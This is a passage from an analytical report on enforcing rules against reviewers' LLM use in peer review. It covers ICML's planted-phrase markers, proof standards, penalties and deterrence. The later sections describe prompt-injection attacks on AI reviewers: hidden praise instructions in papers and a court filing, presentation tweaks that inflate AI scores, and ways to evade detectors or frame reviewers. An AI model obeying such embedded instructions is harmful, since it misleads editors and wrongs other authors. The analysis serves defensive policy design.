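Comparable figures for other professions are hard to find because most surveys, even in peer review, measure AI use without establishing whether a rule forbade it. IOP Publishing (2025) found that 32 percent of the physical scientists it surveyed had used generative AI as reviewers. Their second most common use was to digest or summarise the article, which probably broke many publishers' rules on uploading, but the survey doesn't count breaches. Of those surveyed, 57 percent would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to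 write the report on their own paper.

In health care, the closest figure comes from a survey of more than 500 clinicians and executives by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells clinical software. According to *Are you using 'shadow AI' in your practice?* in Today's Hospitalist, 17 percent admitted using AI tools their organisation hadn't approved, and 41 percent knew a colleague who did. The 41 percent figure can't be used as a corrected estimate of how many people use unapproved tools, because several respondents may know the same colleague.

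A tool can be unapproved without being forbidden. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 70 clinicians on one US hospital's general medicine service. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in their clinical work without the hospital's endorsement, mostly a tool built for doctors. The researchers describe a lack of oversight rather than a ban, so these clinicians may not have broken any rule.

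Swedish doctors had less of an excuse for using ChatGPT, since it has not passed the assessment that EU law requires of software used for diagnosis or treatment. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, discovered this use by accident, when doctors mentioned it in answers to general questions about AI. The survey included only doctors who already used AI, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all doctors break the rule. The doctors wanted to reduce their workload and make up for what the hospital's own systems lacked, reasons that resemble those of the ICML reviewers.

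Jaitley and colleagues asked federal judges about the AI rules in their chambers, but did not ask the clerks who must follow them. Clerks have good reason not to admit breaking these rules. For example, one judge in the survey called citing invented cases or law "a terminable offense".

A survey technique called randomised response could make it safer for clerks, or reviewers, to answer honestly. Each person privately flips a coin. On heads they answer "yes" whatever the truth, and on tails they answer truthfully whether they broke the rule. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but the overall rate can still be recovered:

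share who broke the rule = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1

If 61 percent say "yes", about 22 percent broke the rule. Some people will say "no" even when the coin lands heads, which makes the estimate too low. The coin also adds noise, which would increase the margin of error from about three percentage points to seven with 732 respondents, as in ICML's conservative group.

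## Deciding cases and setting penalties

ICML probably caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke its ban on LLMs. For each reviewer they flagged, the organisers had to decide what the evidence proved and what penalty it justified. Judicial conduct bodies and licensing boards have made similar decisions for decades, using far more procedure than most conferences have time for.

### From a flag to an appeal

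If a review contains both of the phrases that the organisers planted in the paper, the match is only enough to open a case. Before deciding, someone should check for innocent explanations, show the reviewer the evidence, and read the reply. If the reviewer appeals, a person who had no part in the decision should look at the case again.

| Step | ICML 2026 | NIH | New York's judicial conduct commission | Florida's engineering board |
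|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Planted phrases | Mostly reports from other reviewers | Complaint, or the commission's own initiative | Usually a complaint |
| Check | A person examines every match | NIH staff follow up | Staff investigate | Staff investigate; a panel looks for probable cause |
| Notice and reply | No reply stage described | Guaranteed only for some sanctions | Formal charges, written answer, hearing | Formal charges, hearing |
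| Decision | Conference organisers | NIH or another federal office | The commission | The board |
| Appeal | None described | Depends on the sanction | The state's highest court | A state appeals court |
| Standard of proof | None stated | None stated for removing a reviewer | More likely than not | Clear and convincing evidence |

The New York procedure comes from the state's Judiciary Law and the commission's rules, and the Florida procedure from the state's licensing statutes and case law.

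ICML's human check was thorough, but its written rules provide little after that check. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the program chairs, the integrity chair or an Oversight Committee investigate suspected violations. The document mentions no right to reply or appeal, though some reviewers might have had a good explanation. For example, a reviewer using a screen reader could hear the hidden instruction and take it for a request from the organisers.

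ICML had time to give the reviewers whose reviews it flagged a week to reply, since it announced the penalties on March 18 and didn't send authors its decisions until April 30. It could have deleted the flagged reviews immediately, so that area chairs could start looking for replacements, and waited for the replies before rejecting any papers.

Other conferences give the accused a little more chance to respond. In cases of collusion or plagiarism, NeurIPS notifies the people involved and considers their responses, but the program chairs' decision is final because time is short. ICLR rejected papers with invented references and heard appeals afterwards.

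A reply is only useful if the accused can see the evidence. An organiser may hesitate to reveal a planted phrase, but it no longer needs to be secret once the reviews are in, because next year's conference will draw new ones.

An appeal also needs someone independent to hear it. In 2025 the language processing conference EMNLP rejected papers by authors who had delivered none of their assigned reviews. When some of them asked to appeal, the program chairs defended the decision in a letter, saying they had reached it after two months of discussion with the reviewing system's editors and the ACL's ethics committee (EMNLP, 2025). So the people best placed to hear an appeal had already helped make the decision. ICML could avoid this problem by letting the chairs decide cases and reserving the Oversight Committee for appeals.

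At NIH, the procedure depends on the sanction. For the most serious one, a government-wide ban called debarment, federal rules require written notice and a chance to contest it. The federal research misconduct rule also has a formal process, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *ORI Research Misconduct Final Rule Redline* (2024) lists its provisions on a charge letter and an appeals board. But that rule covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so it probably wouldn't apply to a reviewer who only uploaded an application to a chatbot.

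NIH's larger problem is detecting violations. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Has Acted To Protect Confidential Information Handled by Peer Reviewers* (2020), the agency relied mainly on reviewers to report suspicious activity by other reviewers, though it was also starting to use technology. Reviewers may notice a colleague leaking an application to a competitor, but they won't see a colleague paste one into a chatbot at home.

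### How certain should the institution be?

A standard of proof is the level of certainty an institution needs before it punishes someone. It follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the person broke the rule, *W* the harm done by a wrongful penalty, and *M* the harm done by letting a breach go unpunished. Punishing does less expected harm than not punishing when:

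(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *M*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed breach, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

| A wrongful penalty is | Punish only above |
|---|---|
| As bad as a missed breach | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 75% |
| 10 times as bad | 91% |
| 100 times as bad | 99% |

Legal standards are less exact. New York's commission must prove judicial misconduct by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely than not, or just over 50 percent. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence against judges and lawyers, a higher standard with no official percentage. For licensing boards, Hawaii uses the lower standard, but in *Ferris v. Turlington* (1987) Florida's Supreme Court required the higher one for revoking a licence.

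Under the formula, applying the lower standard means treating the end of an innocent engineer's career as no worse than letting a guilty one keep practicing. That can be reasonable when a missed breach might lead to a collapsed building, but it is much harder to defend in peer review, where a missed breach usually means one bad review among several.

ICML put the chance of even one coincidental marker match among its conservative-policy reviews at 1 in 10,000. That is about one in eight million for each of the 795 reviews it flagged. The remaining doubt comes from explanations other than coincidence. If 1 percent of the 506 flagged reviewers had an innocent explanation that the human check missed, the organisers would be 99 percent certain of each case, well above the 91 percent threshold. They would also have punished about five innocent people, who might have cleared themselves if given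 a chance to reply.

In the earlier example of a conference that allows polishing, a flag from the detector Pangram was correct 94 percent of the time if an LLM wrote 20 percent of all reviews, but 61 percent of the time if it wrote 2 percent. For a flag to be correct 91 percent of the time, an LLM must have written at least 12.6 percent of the reviews. The organisers don't know what share an LLM wrote, so they can't tell whether a flag is enough evidence.

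Editors can combine these odds with other evidence. Odds of 61 to 39 that a reviewer delegated the review are about 1.6 to 1, and the threshold is 10 to 1. An editor who questions the reviewer would therefore need a result at least 6.4 times as common among people who delegated the review as among people who only used AI to polish it. Complete ignorance of the paper's main experiment might qualify, but a hesitant answer wouldn't.

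If a rule forbids citing works that do not exist, a careful search and a request for the source can bring certainty that a reviewer broke it close to 100 percent. A fabricated citation is weaker evidence that the reviewer broke a rule against delegation, because an LLM may have inserted it while polishing the text, or the reviewer may have copied it from another paper.

A heavier penalty also requires stronger proof of fault. ACL rejected more than 100 accepted papers over invented references and required them to go through normal resubmission, so their authors lost time but could still publish the work. Reiter (2026), who supports rejecting papers with fabricated citations, reports in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that the ACL conferences' reviewing system may now also reject other submissions by the same authors. To reject papers with sound references as well, the organisers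 should be more certain that the authors were at fault than they need to be to reject only the defective paper.

By the same reasoning, an area chair could reasonably set aside a doubtful review at 50 or 60 percent certainty, because the reviewer loses little if the suspicion is wrong. An institution that treats removing the review and punishing the reviewer as one decision will either keep too many bad reviews or punish too many innocent reviewers.

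### What ICML did to the people it caught

ICML made several decisions, and they applied to different groups:

| Group | Reviewers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged under the conservative policy | 506 | ICML deleted their 795 flagged reviews |
| Those who were the reciprocal reviewer for an active submission | 398 | ICML also rejected the 497 papers they were reviewing for |
| The rest of those flagged | 108 | No paper rejected |
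| Those with more than half of their reviews flagged | 51 | ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool |

The 51 reviewers in the last row also belong to one of the two groups above it.

The 497 papers were linked to 398 reciprocal reviewers, not 506 as the original announcement said. Agarwal and colleagues corrected the figure eight days later. A reciprocal reviewer is the author nominated on a paper to serve as a reviewer, and one person could serve for several papers. The other 108 reviewers had broken the same rule, but no active submission depended on their service.

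ICML could have gone further, because its ethics rules allow it to reject every paper on which an offending reviewer is an author, whether or not that person is the reciprocal reviewer. In practice, one reviewer might have two papers rejected while another who did the same thing had only a review removed.

ICML has reported no appeals or reversals. Agarwal and colleagues thanked reviewers who had written to acknowledge their violation, so at least some accepted the finding. Kim and colleagues, writing after the conference, still report 497 rejections, which suggests that ICML reversed few, if any. The lack of reversals is weak evidence that the findings were right, since people rarely win appeals when there is no formal procedure.

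### The co-authors' objection

ICML's penalty applied to all of a paper's authors, so a doctoral student could have a paper rejected because a supervisor who coauthored it had used ChatGPT to review someone else's.

The organisers justify the penalty mainly by reciprocity. Each submission uses several people's time, and its authors agree to supply a reviewer in return. If that reviewer breaks the rules, the authors have not kept their side of the agreement. ICML had also warned before the deadline that reviewers who failed in their duties could lose all their papers. The penalty gives co-authors a reason to choose their reviewer carefully.

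Other conferences had set precedents. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* notes that CVPR 2025 rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted because of "highly irresponsible" reviews. EMNLP penalized 69 of its 13,048 reviewers and said it regretted the effect on their co-authors. Some authors offered to remove the offending reviewer from the author list so the paper could proceed. EMNLP seriously considered this but refused because the ACL's authorship guidelines didn't allow it. The refusal makes sense because an author list should show who did the work.

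The reciprocity argument justifies some loss to the paper, but co-authors could have done little to prevent the breach beyond reminding the nominated reviewer of the rule. ICML requires reviewers to keep everything about the papers they review confidential, so a co-author who asked to see the reviews would have been inviting another violation. NeurIPS at least tells all co-authors which of them are reviewing, so they know beforehand that their paper depends on a colleague's conduct.

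A fairer penalty would bar the offender from submitting to the next conference. Future co-authors would know about the ban before they started a joint paper, and current co-authors would not have their paper rejected. But a penalty a year away probably deters people less, especially students who expect to leave research. A conference that prefers immediate rejection could let the co-authors save the paper by quickly supplying qualified replacements for the deleted reviews.

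### When does a penalty deter?

A purely self-interested reviewer obeys a rule if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain

If the chance of being caught is 18 percent, the penalty must exceed about 5.6 times the gain (1/0.18) to deter a violation. If the true chance is 9 percent, as it would be if half of the uncaught reviewers had used an LLM, the penalty must exceed about 11 times the gain.

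ICML's penalty can be roughly estimated in lost acceptances. The 398 reciprocal reviewers lost an average of 1.25 papers each. ICML accepted 26.6 percent of all submissions, so the average loss was about a third of an acceptance per reviewer (1.25 × 0.266 = 0.33). Multiplying by the 18 percent chance of being caught gives an expected penalty of 0.06 acceptances.

Suppose an LLM saves a reviewer ten hours, two on each of five reviews. The expected penalty outweighs that saving if the reviewer values an accepted paper at more than about 167 hours of work, or roughly four weeks, and most machine learning researchers surely do. On these numbers, ICML's penalty was large enough to deter a well-informed reviewer, yet about a quarter of the reviewers under the ban seem to have broken it.

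One explanation is that people respond to how likely they think they are to be caught. ICML had never done this before, so many reviewers may have assumed that nobody would check. The next reviewers will know about the 497 papers, so the same penalty may deter more of them.

The 18 percent is also an average. No penalty deters a breach that the marker can't detect, such as pasting only one's own draft into ChatGPT. But a reviewer who uploaded the paper and copied the output had perhaps an 80 percent risk of being caught, so a penalty worth 1.25 times the gain would have been enough to deter them.

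The price leaves out other things:

- **The quality of the paper.** An author with a 60 percent chance of acceptance loses far more than one whose paper had no hope. The penalty is therefore weakest for people who submit poor papers, and they may also be the ones who review carelessly.
- **Resubmission.** The authors can send a rejected paper to another conference, so they may lose several months rather than the publication.
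- **Reputation.** The offender has to explain the rejection to their co-authors. ICML also keeps a list of people who have violated its ethics standards and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask.
- **Harm to other people.** If the 497 papers were typical, ICML would have accepted about 132 of them. The co-authors' losses are a real cost of the penalty, but they deter the reviewer only as far as the reviewer cares about them.

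A larger penalty does more harm when it is imposed wrongly, so the institution needs stronger evidence to impose it and will catch fewer people. The formula omits this effect, which makes raising the penalty look equivalent to raising the chance of detection. ICML could ignore the effect because its markers were so reliable, but an institution that depends on detectors would do better to combine a modest penalty with more frequent checks.

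One critic quoted in Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* predicted that the rejections would only demotivate reviewers, who would avoid the policy that bans AI. Some avoidance would be welcome, because reviewers who want to use an LLM should choose the permissive policy, which leaves authors who require the ban with reviewers who are more likely to obey it. But it would be a problem if too few reviewers remained for the 29 percent of papers that require the ban.

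### Sanctions outside conferences

NIH has the most severe written sanctions for its reviewers. It can inform a reviewer's university, end their service, refer the case to investigators, or seek debarment, which Ohio State University explains would prohibit the person from doing business with the federal government. NIH can also withdraw an application or defer it to a later round, according to another of its documents. The Inspector General found that NIH had dismissed reviewers for disclosing confidential information and referred some to law enforcement, but those cases predate ChatGPT.

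Reviewers also sign their confidentiality certification under a law that punishes knowingly false statements to the government with up to five years in prison. A reviewer who meant to comply when signing, then pasted an application into a chatbot a week later, has broken a promise but may not have made a false statement, so the penalty may not apply. Requiring reviewers to sign a second certification after the meeting, with the sentence "I did not enter any application into an AI tool," would close this gap.

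Judges have much more protection. New York's commission can admonish, censure or remove a state judge. A federal judicial council can reprimand a judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment. In the AI cases so far, most of the consequences have been remedies for the litigants. For example, the Fifth Circuit reassigned Judge Wingate's case to protect the parties, but did not punish the judge.

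Licensing boards have the most practical range of penalties. They can reprimand an engineer, require an ethics course, impose a fine of a few thousand dollars, or take away the licence. North Carolina's board mostly used the milder sanctions, which let a board punish a first lapse without ending a career. A conference that relies on rejecting papers has few options between a warning and a rejection that wastes months of work.

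### Why volunteers are hard to punish

The obvious penalty for a peer reviewer is to stop asking them to review. This is a weaker penalty than revoking a licence, because reviewing is usually unpaid, while a licence holder needs the licence to earn a living. For reviewers who find the work a burden, removal is closer to a reward, and this may have been true of some of the 51 people ICML removed from its reviewer pool.

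An institution can punish a volunteer only through something else the person wants from it. ICML could punish its reviewers because most of them were also authors with papers under consideration. NIH has similar leverage, since the Inspector General notes that its reviewers typically hold or have held NIH grants. A journal has almost no leverage over a retired professor it asks for a review.

A conference can penalize reviewers who are also authors without rejecting their papers. At NeurIPS, authors who are late with their own reviewing can't see the reviews of their papers until they finish, or until two days before the response period ends. Their co-authors also lose access, but only for a short time. NeurIPS keeps rejection as a last resort for gross negligence, after the reviewer has had a chance to fix the problem. Giving reviewers that chance suits late or careless reviews better than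 secret delegation, because a reviewer can't undo the delegation after seeing the LLM's verdict.

Sharing names between conferences gives institutions more leverage over people who have nothing under review, such as many of ICML's 108. But if one conference makes a mistake, the person is penalized everywhere they submit. A conference should share a name only after the person has seen the evidence and had a chance to reply and appeal.

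## Testing the rules against people who try to beat them

The reviewers ICML caught had mostly uploaded a paper to an LLM and copied the answer into the review form. Next year's reviewers will know about the 497 rejected papers, and some of them will still want to use an LLM. If ICML then flags half as many people, the organisers won't know whether fewer reviewers broke the rule or more of them hid it. If half of the 506 flagged reviewers had hidden their LLM use, ICML would have caught 9 percent of violators instead of 18, based on the earlier estimate of about 2,850, even though the number of violators was the same.

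Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key. Rules about AI need to be tested under a similar assumption, because an institution can't keep its methods secret for long once it starts punishing people. Data for such tests are scarce. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found that studies rarely track the full sequence in which a conference adds a safeguard, people react to it, and the conference responds.

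### Four adversaries

Careless violators break the rule without trying to hide it, while informed violators know how the institution checks and avoid leaving evidence those checks would find. Someone who isn't flagged is not necessarily an informed violator, because many ordinary uses of an LLM never trigger a marker.

The other two adversaries, who may not be evaluators, are the manipulator and the false accuser. A manipulator is a person being judged, such as an author, applicant or litigant, who tries to sway an AI system that might do the judging. A false accuser tries to get an honest evaluator punished, and an author who received a harsh review has an obvious motive to do so.

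### Instructions hidden by authors

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for praise. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Columbia University and South Korea's KAIST, according to the report as quoted in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Ten asked only for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three specified what the review should say, including which trivial weaknesses to mention.

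The true number is probably higher, because authors can hide an instruction in the version they submit and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports a case of the reverse, in which Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct, found an instruction inside a figure in a preprint but not in the journal version. The article also reports that the publisher of *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* retracted a paper that had contained a hidden prompt.

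Simple instructions like these don't always work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one and found that the LLM still listed negatives, and would have given a very positive review without the instruction. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. But Lin also cites an experiment in which injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. The results depend on the model and on what the reviewer asks for.

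ICML had already chosen its 2025 papers when it learned that some submissions contained instructions meant for LLM reviewers. It found a handful of cases among the accepted papers and reported the authors to its oversight bodies, but it let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls such an instruction scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were forbidden to use LLMs. It compares the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one.

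For 2026, ICML prohibited authors from attempting prompt injection. If a paper breaks this rule, ICML may reject every submission by any of its authors, including those who didn't know about the injected instruction. Co-authors could realistically be unaware of it. Blog of the APA quotes an author who added a hidden prompt to a paper without consulting the co-authors. Another conference had rejected the paper because of the prompt.

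A Connecticut judge took a similar view of an attempt that could not have succeeded. In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, a plaintiff without a lawyer, filed a motion containing tiny white text that told any AI model to agree with the motion. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that a person at the court noticed the text and that the court doesn't use AI to process documents. Elliott told the judge that the text was an audit of the court's AI systems. The judge ordered him to file all documents on paper and in person, according to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026). Techdirt's *prompt injection* page adds that a Brazilian labour court fined lawyers for the same trick earlier that year.

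### Swaying an AI reviewer in plain sight

A ban on hidden text still allows people to manipulate AI reviewers by changing how a paper is presented. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who kept each paper's scientific evidence fixed and changed only its presentation in response to an AI reviewer's feedback. Across three reviewer models, this succeeded 75.1 percent of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) tested 100 papers from several disciplines and found AI reviewers highly vulnerable to superficial rewording of the abstract alone.

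No conference could sensibly ban edits meant to get a better review from a model. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) notes that such edits fall within normal academic writing, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) observes that an author can have an LLM rewrite a paper without violating any current conference policy. An editor who sees only the final version can't tell whether the author made the edits for that reason or for clarity.

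AI reviewers can miss flawed science, which makes their sensitivity to presentation a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dycke and Gurevych made 391 edits that broke the support for a paper's claims and 540 harmless ones. The automated reviewers they tested gave the two groups scores that did not differ significantly. This serious weakness is not universal, since AAAI's multi-stage system caught 64 percent of planted errors. People are also swayed by presentation, and there is still little evidence that manipulation has changed official decisions.

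The danger grows as more evaluations go through a model. Official AI tools are spreading. For example, the organisers of CHI 2027 announced a pilot of several in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Secret delegation by a reviewer is worse in one respect, because the editor sees what looks like a person's opinion and has no reason to check whether the paper misled a model.

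### Why organisers may do what authors may not

ICML punishes authors for hiding instructions to an LLM in their papers, but it also hides its own instructions in those papers. In 2025 it distinguished the two by purpose, calling hidden prompts "acceptable" if they were meant to detect LLM use. This lets any author who hides a prompt claim that purpose. Some authors did, and Elliott later made the same claim in court.

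Lin answers this defence well by pointing out that a real trap would contain a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, that exposed AI use without helping the author. The instructions in all 18 papers favoured the author. But this argument doesn't apply to an author who plants a neutral phrase, which ICML's 2026 rule also appears to forbid.

The better distinction is between people who are accountable for the process and people who have a stake in its outcome. Organisers gain nothing from one paper's acceptance, and they can announce the markers beforehand, record how they chose them and hear appeals. If they do none of this, they have a much weaker claim to be different from the authors they punish.

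A model that ignores instructions hidden in documents would protect against manipulation, but it would also ignore the organisers' markers, and no rule can change that. Conferences that rely on markers therefore depend on a flaw that developers have good reasons to fix, since hidden instructions are a security problem far beyond peer review. Wang and colleagues report that some models already resist such instructions much better than others.

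### How to get an honest reviewer accused

An author who plants markers could use them to frame a reviewer. Suppose the author hides 20 ordinary phrases, each found in 5 percent of honest reviews. If the phrases occur independently, the chance that an honest review contains at least one is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). With three honest reviewers, the chance that at least one of them uses a hidden phrase is 95 percent. The author then shows the editor the phrase that matched and doesn't mention the other 19.

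The editor can't rule this out, because only the author knows how many phrases the author chose and when. The institution therefore has to draw the markers itself, after submission, and keep the list hidden from authors and reviewers. It should also lodge a sealed copy with someone outside the organising team before any reviews arrive. Otherwise an accused reviewer has only the organisers' word that the phrase wasn't chosen after the reviews came in.

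Keeping the list secret is hard. Sara Atito, who saw the same prompt in every paper she reviewed for NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that she also found it in the conference's prepared copy of her own paper. Someone who knows a reviewer's marker could try to get the reviewer to repeat it innocently. Drawing different phrases for each paper limits the damage, as does testing only the first version of a review, written before the authors reply.

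### Seven designs once everyone knows how they work

Bans backed by markers protect honest reviewers well even when the method is public, because the phrases remain secret. They do little to stop informed violators, who only need to know that markers exist to evade them. Agarwal and colleagues admit that their method was "not a difficult measure to circumvent". Yet 506 people triggered it after news of it was out, so some people remain careless despite the publicity. Bans also leave manipulators fewer AI readers to target, since some reviewers obey.

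Detectors can be surprisingly hard to fool. Saha and colleagues put fully AI-written reviews through a tool meant to evade detection, and two detectors still labelled most of them "AI" or "Mixed" (92.8 percent for Pangram and 86.7 percent for GPTZero). That is useful evidence under a total ban, but not under a rule that allows AI only for polishing, because a "Mixed" review may comply with that rule. The tool also made honestly polished reviews more likely to be labelled "AI", so it would have backfired on a nervous reviewer who used it. These results cover one kind of disguise, and other experiments have found large drops in detectors' accuracy when people altered the text. People can also use detectors to make false accusations, by running one on a review and reporting only the passage with the worst score.

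An informed violator can lie on a disclosure form, even though the form has no hidden mechanism to learn about. In *Beyond disclosure*, Poon argues that a reviewer's declaration is "auditable by nobody" while the review stays hidden from readers, and suggests linking disclosure to published reviews. Poon works for XSci, a preprint platform that offers both AI and human review. Publishing reviews would let more people spot invented references, but it wouldn't show who found a paper's weaknesses, so it would help check a declaration's claims about the review's text but not about the work behind it.

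Supplying a tool with logs doesn't stop violators who open a different one. It helps mainly against manipulators, because the institution controls what the model receives and can screen papers for hidden text first. Wang and colleagues warn that such defences can fail, citing a detection prompt that caught many fixed instructions but became less effective once attackers could adjust to it. Screening also can't stop ordinary rewriting, and if every reviewer uses the same model, authors have a single target to practise on.

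Random audits lose the least effectiveness when reviewers know about them. Reviewers can't avoid being selected, and a reviewer who expects questions about a paper has to understand it, which takes most of the work that delegation was supposed to save. Someone who breaks the rule and knows about the audits might still prepare from an LLM's summary and get through an easy conversation, so auditors should ask about details the review relies on. Nobody gains by making a false accusation, because complaints don't affect who is selected.

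Holding signers liable works against people who sign obvious errors, such as the lawyers who submitted invented citations. But a violator who knows how the rule is enforced removes the errors that are easy to find and accepts the risk of the rest. Liability also gives signers a reason to check whether a document has misled their AI tool, and it makes false accusations harder because the accuser must point to a real defect in the work.

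Volume caps limit how many times a manipulator can try, without anyone having to judge how a text was produced. Manipulators usually get around a cap by spreading the work over more names, as large laboratories could under NIH's rule. ICML took a different approach to authors who split one idea into many papers. Agarwal and colleagues required an author's related submissions to cite and discuss each other, and warned that a breach could get them all rejected. This rule is harder to administer than a cap because someone has to decide which papers are related.

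In the table, "strong" against a false accuser means that the design gives the accuser little to work with.

| Design | Careless violator | Informed violator | Manipulator | False accuser | What the verdicts rest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with markers | Strong: copied text contains the phrase | Weak: knowing that markers exist is enough | Partial: fewer reviewers use AI | Strong, if the institution draws and keeps the phrases | Data on careless violators and on the ban's effect; otherwise argument |
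| Ban with detectors | Partial: catches AI-written reviews, misses much polishing | Partial: survives some disguises | Partial: fewer reviewers use AI | Weak: the accuser can pick the worst passage | Data on violators and on the ban's effect; argument on accusers |
| Disclosure form | Weak: a false answer usually stands | Weak: the violator lies | Partial: shows the editor which declared uses to check | Strong: a false answer needs outside proof | Data on low disclosure rates; otherwise argument |
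| Supplied tool with logs | Partial: records only its own use | Weak: the violator uses another tool | Partial: screening stops hidden text, not rewriting | Strong: the log can support an honest reviewer | Data on manipulators; otherwise argument |
| Random audits | Strong, if auditors check enough cases | Partial: the violator must understand the work | Partial: an auditor may notice what the review missed | Strong: accusers can't choose the cases | Argument and arithmetic |
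| Liability of the signer | Strong for visible errors | Weak: clean-looking work passes | Partial: the signer has a reason to check | Strong: the accuser needs a real defect | Court cases on careless violators; otherwise argument |
| Volume cap | Weak: limits quantity, not delegation | Weak: same reason | Partial: allows fewer attempts | Strong: no accusation depends on it | Argument |

Institutions can combine these designs, but adding more doesn't always help. Informed violators can evade markers, forms and logs alike by working outside the institution's view, so using all three against them is not much better than using one. Random questioning adds more because it tests what the person knows.

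### Should institutions judge only the quality of the work?

If people who know how the checks on AI use work can evade most of them, an institution could stop policing tools and judge only the work. ICLR already does this in part by punishing false claims whether or not an LLM produced them. This approach treats careless work the same whether or not the person used AI, and it removes the reason to hide AI use. Kim and colleagues cite researchers who argue that bans mainly encourage people to hide it.

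Institutions can also raise quality without asking about tools or accusing anyone. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 ICLR 2025 reviews in which some reviewers received automated feedback on their drafts. Of those who received it, 27 percent revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

The reply is that work can look good even when no judgment went into it. In one study that Wang and colleagues discuss, 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent and the top-rated human review scored 48.2 percent. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct, and the AI reviews overlapped with each other much more than the human ones did. An editor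 who graded each review separately would have rated the AI's highly, and would have noticed the loss of independence only by comparing several reviews.

Successful manipulation also leaves no visible fault in the review. If an author's presentation leads a model to overlook a fatal weakness, the review may still be polite, specific and accurate in every sentence. It omits a criticism, and an editor can notice the omission only by doing the reviewer's job and studying the paper closely enough to find the weakness.

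Measuring quality properly is therefore hard. Organisers could plant errors in some papers and see which reviewers find them, but human reviewers miss such errors so often that penalising misses would punish nearly every honest reviewer.

Judging work only by its quality can be enough when someone can check the answer without repeating the judgment. A court can look up a citation and an engineering board can recalculate a load, so neither needs to consider whether someone used AI for those tasks. Nobody can check a reviewer's view of a paper's significance, or a judge's view of a witness's honesty, in that way. In those cases the institution is relying on a particular person to have thought about the question, and a rule that ignores how that person formed the opinion doesn't require that thinking. The institution can still base penalties on provable defects, as long as the rule also requires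 the person to do the judging and the institution sometimes asks them to explain their reasoning.
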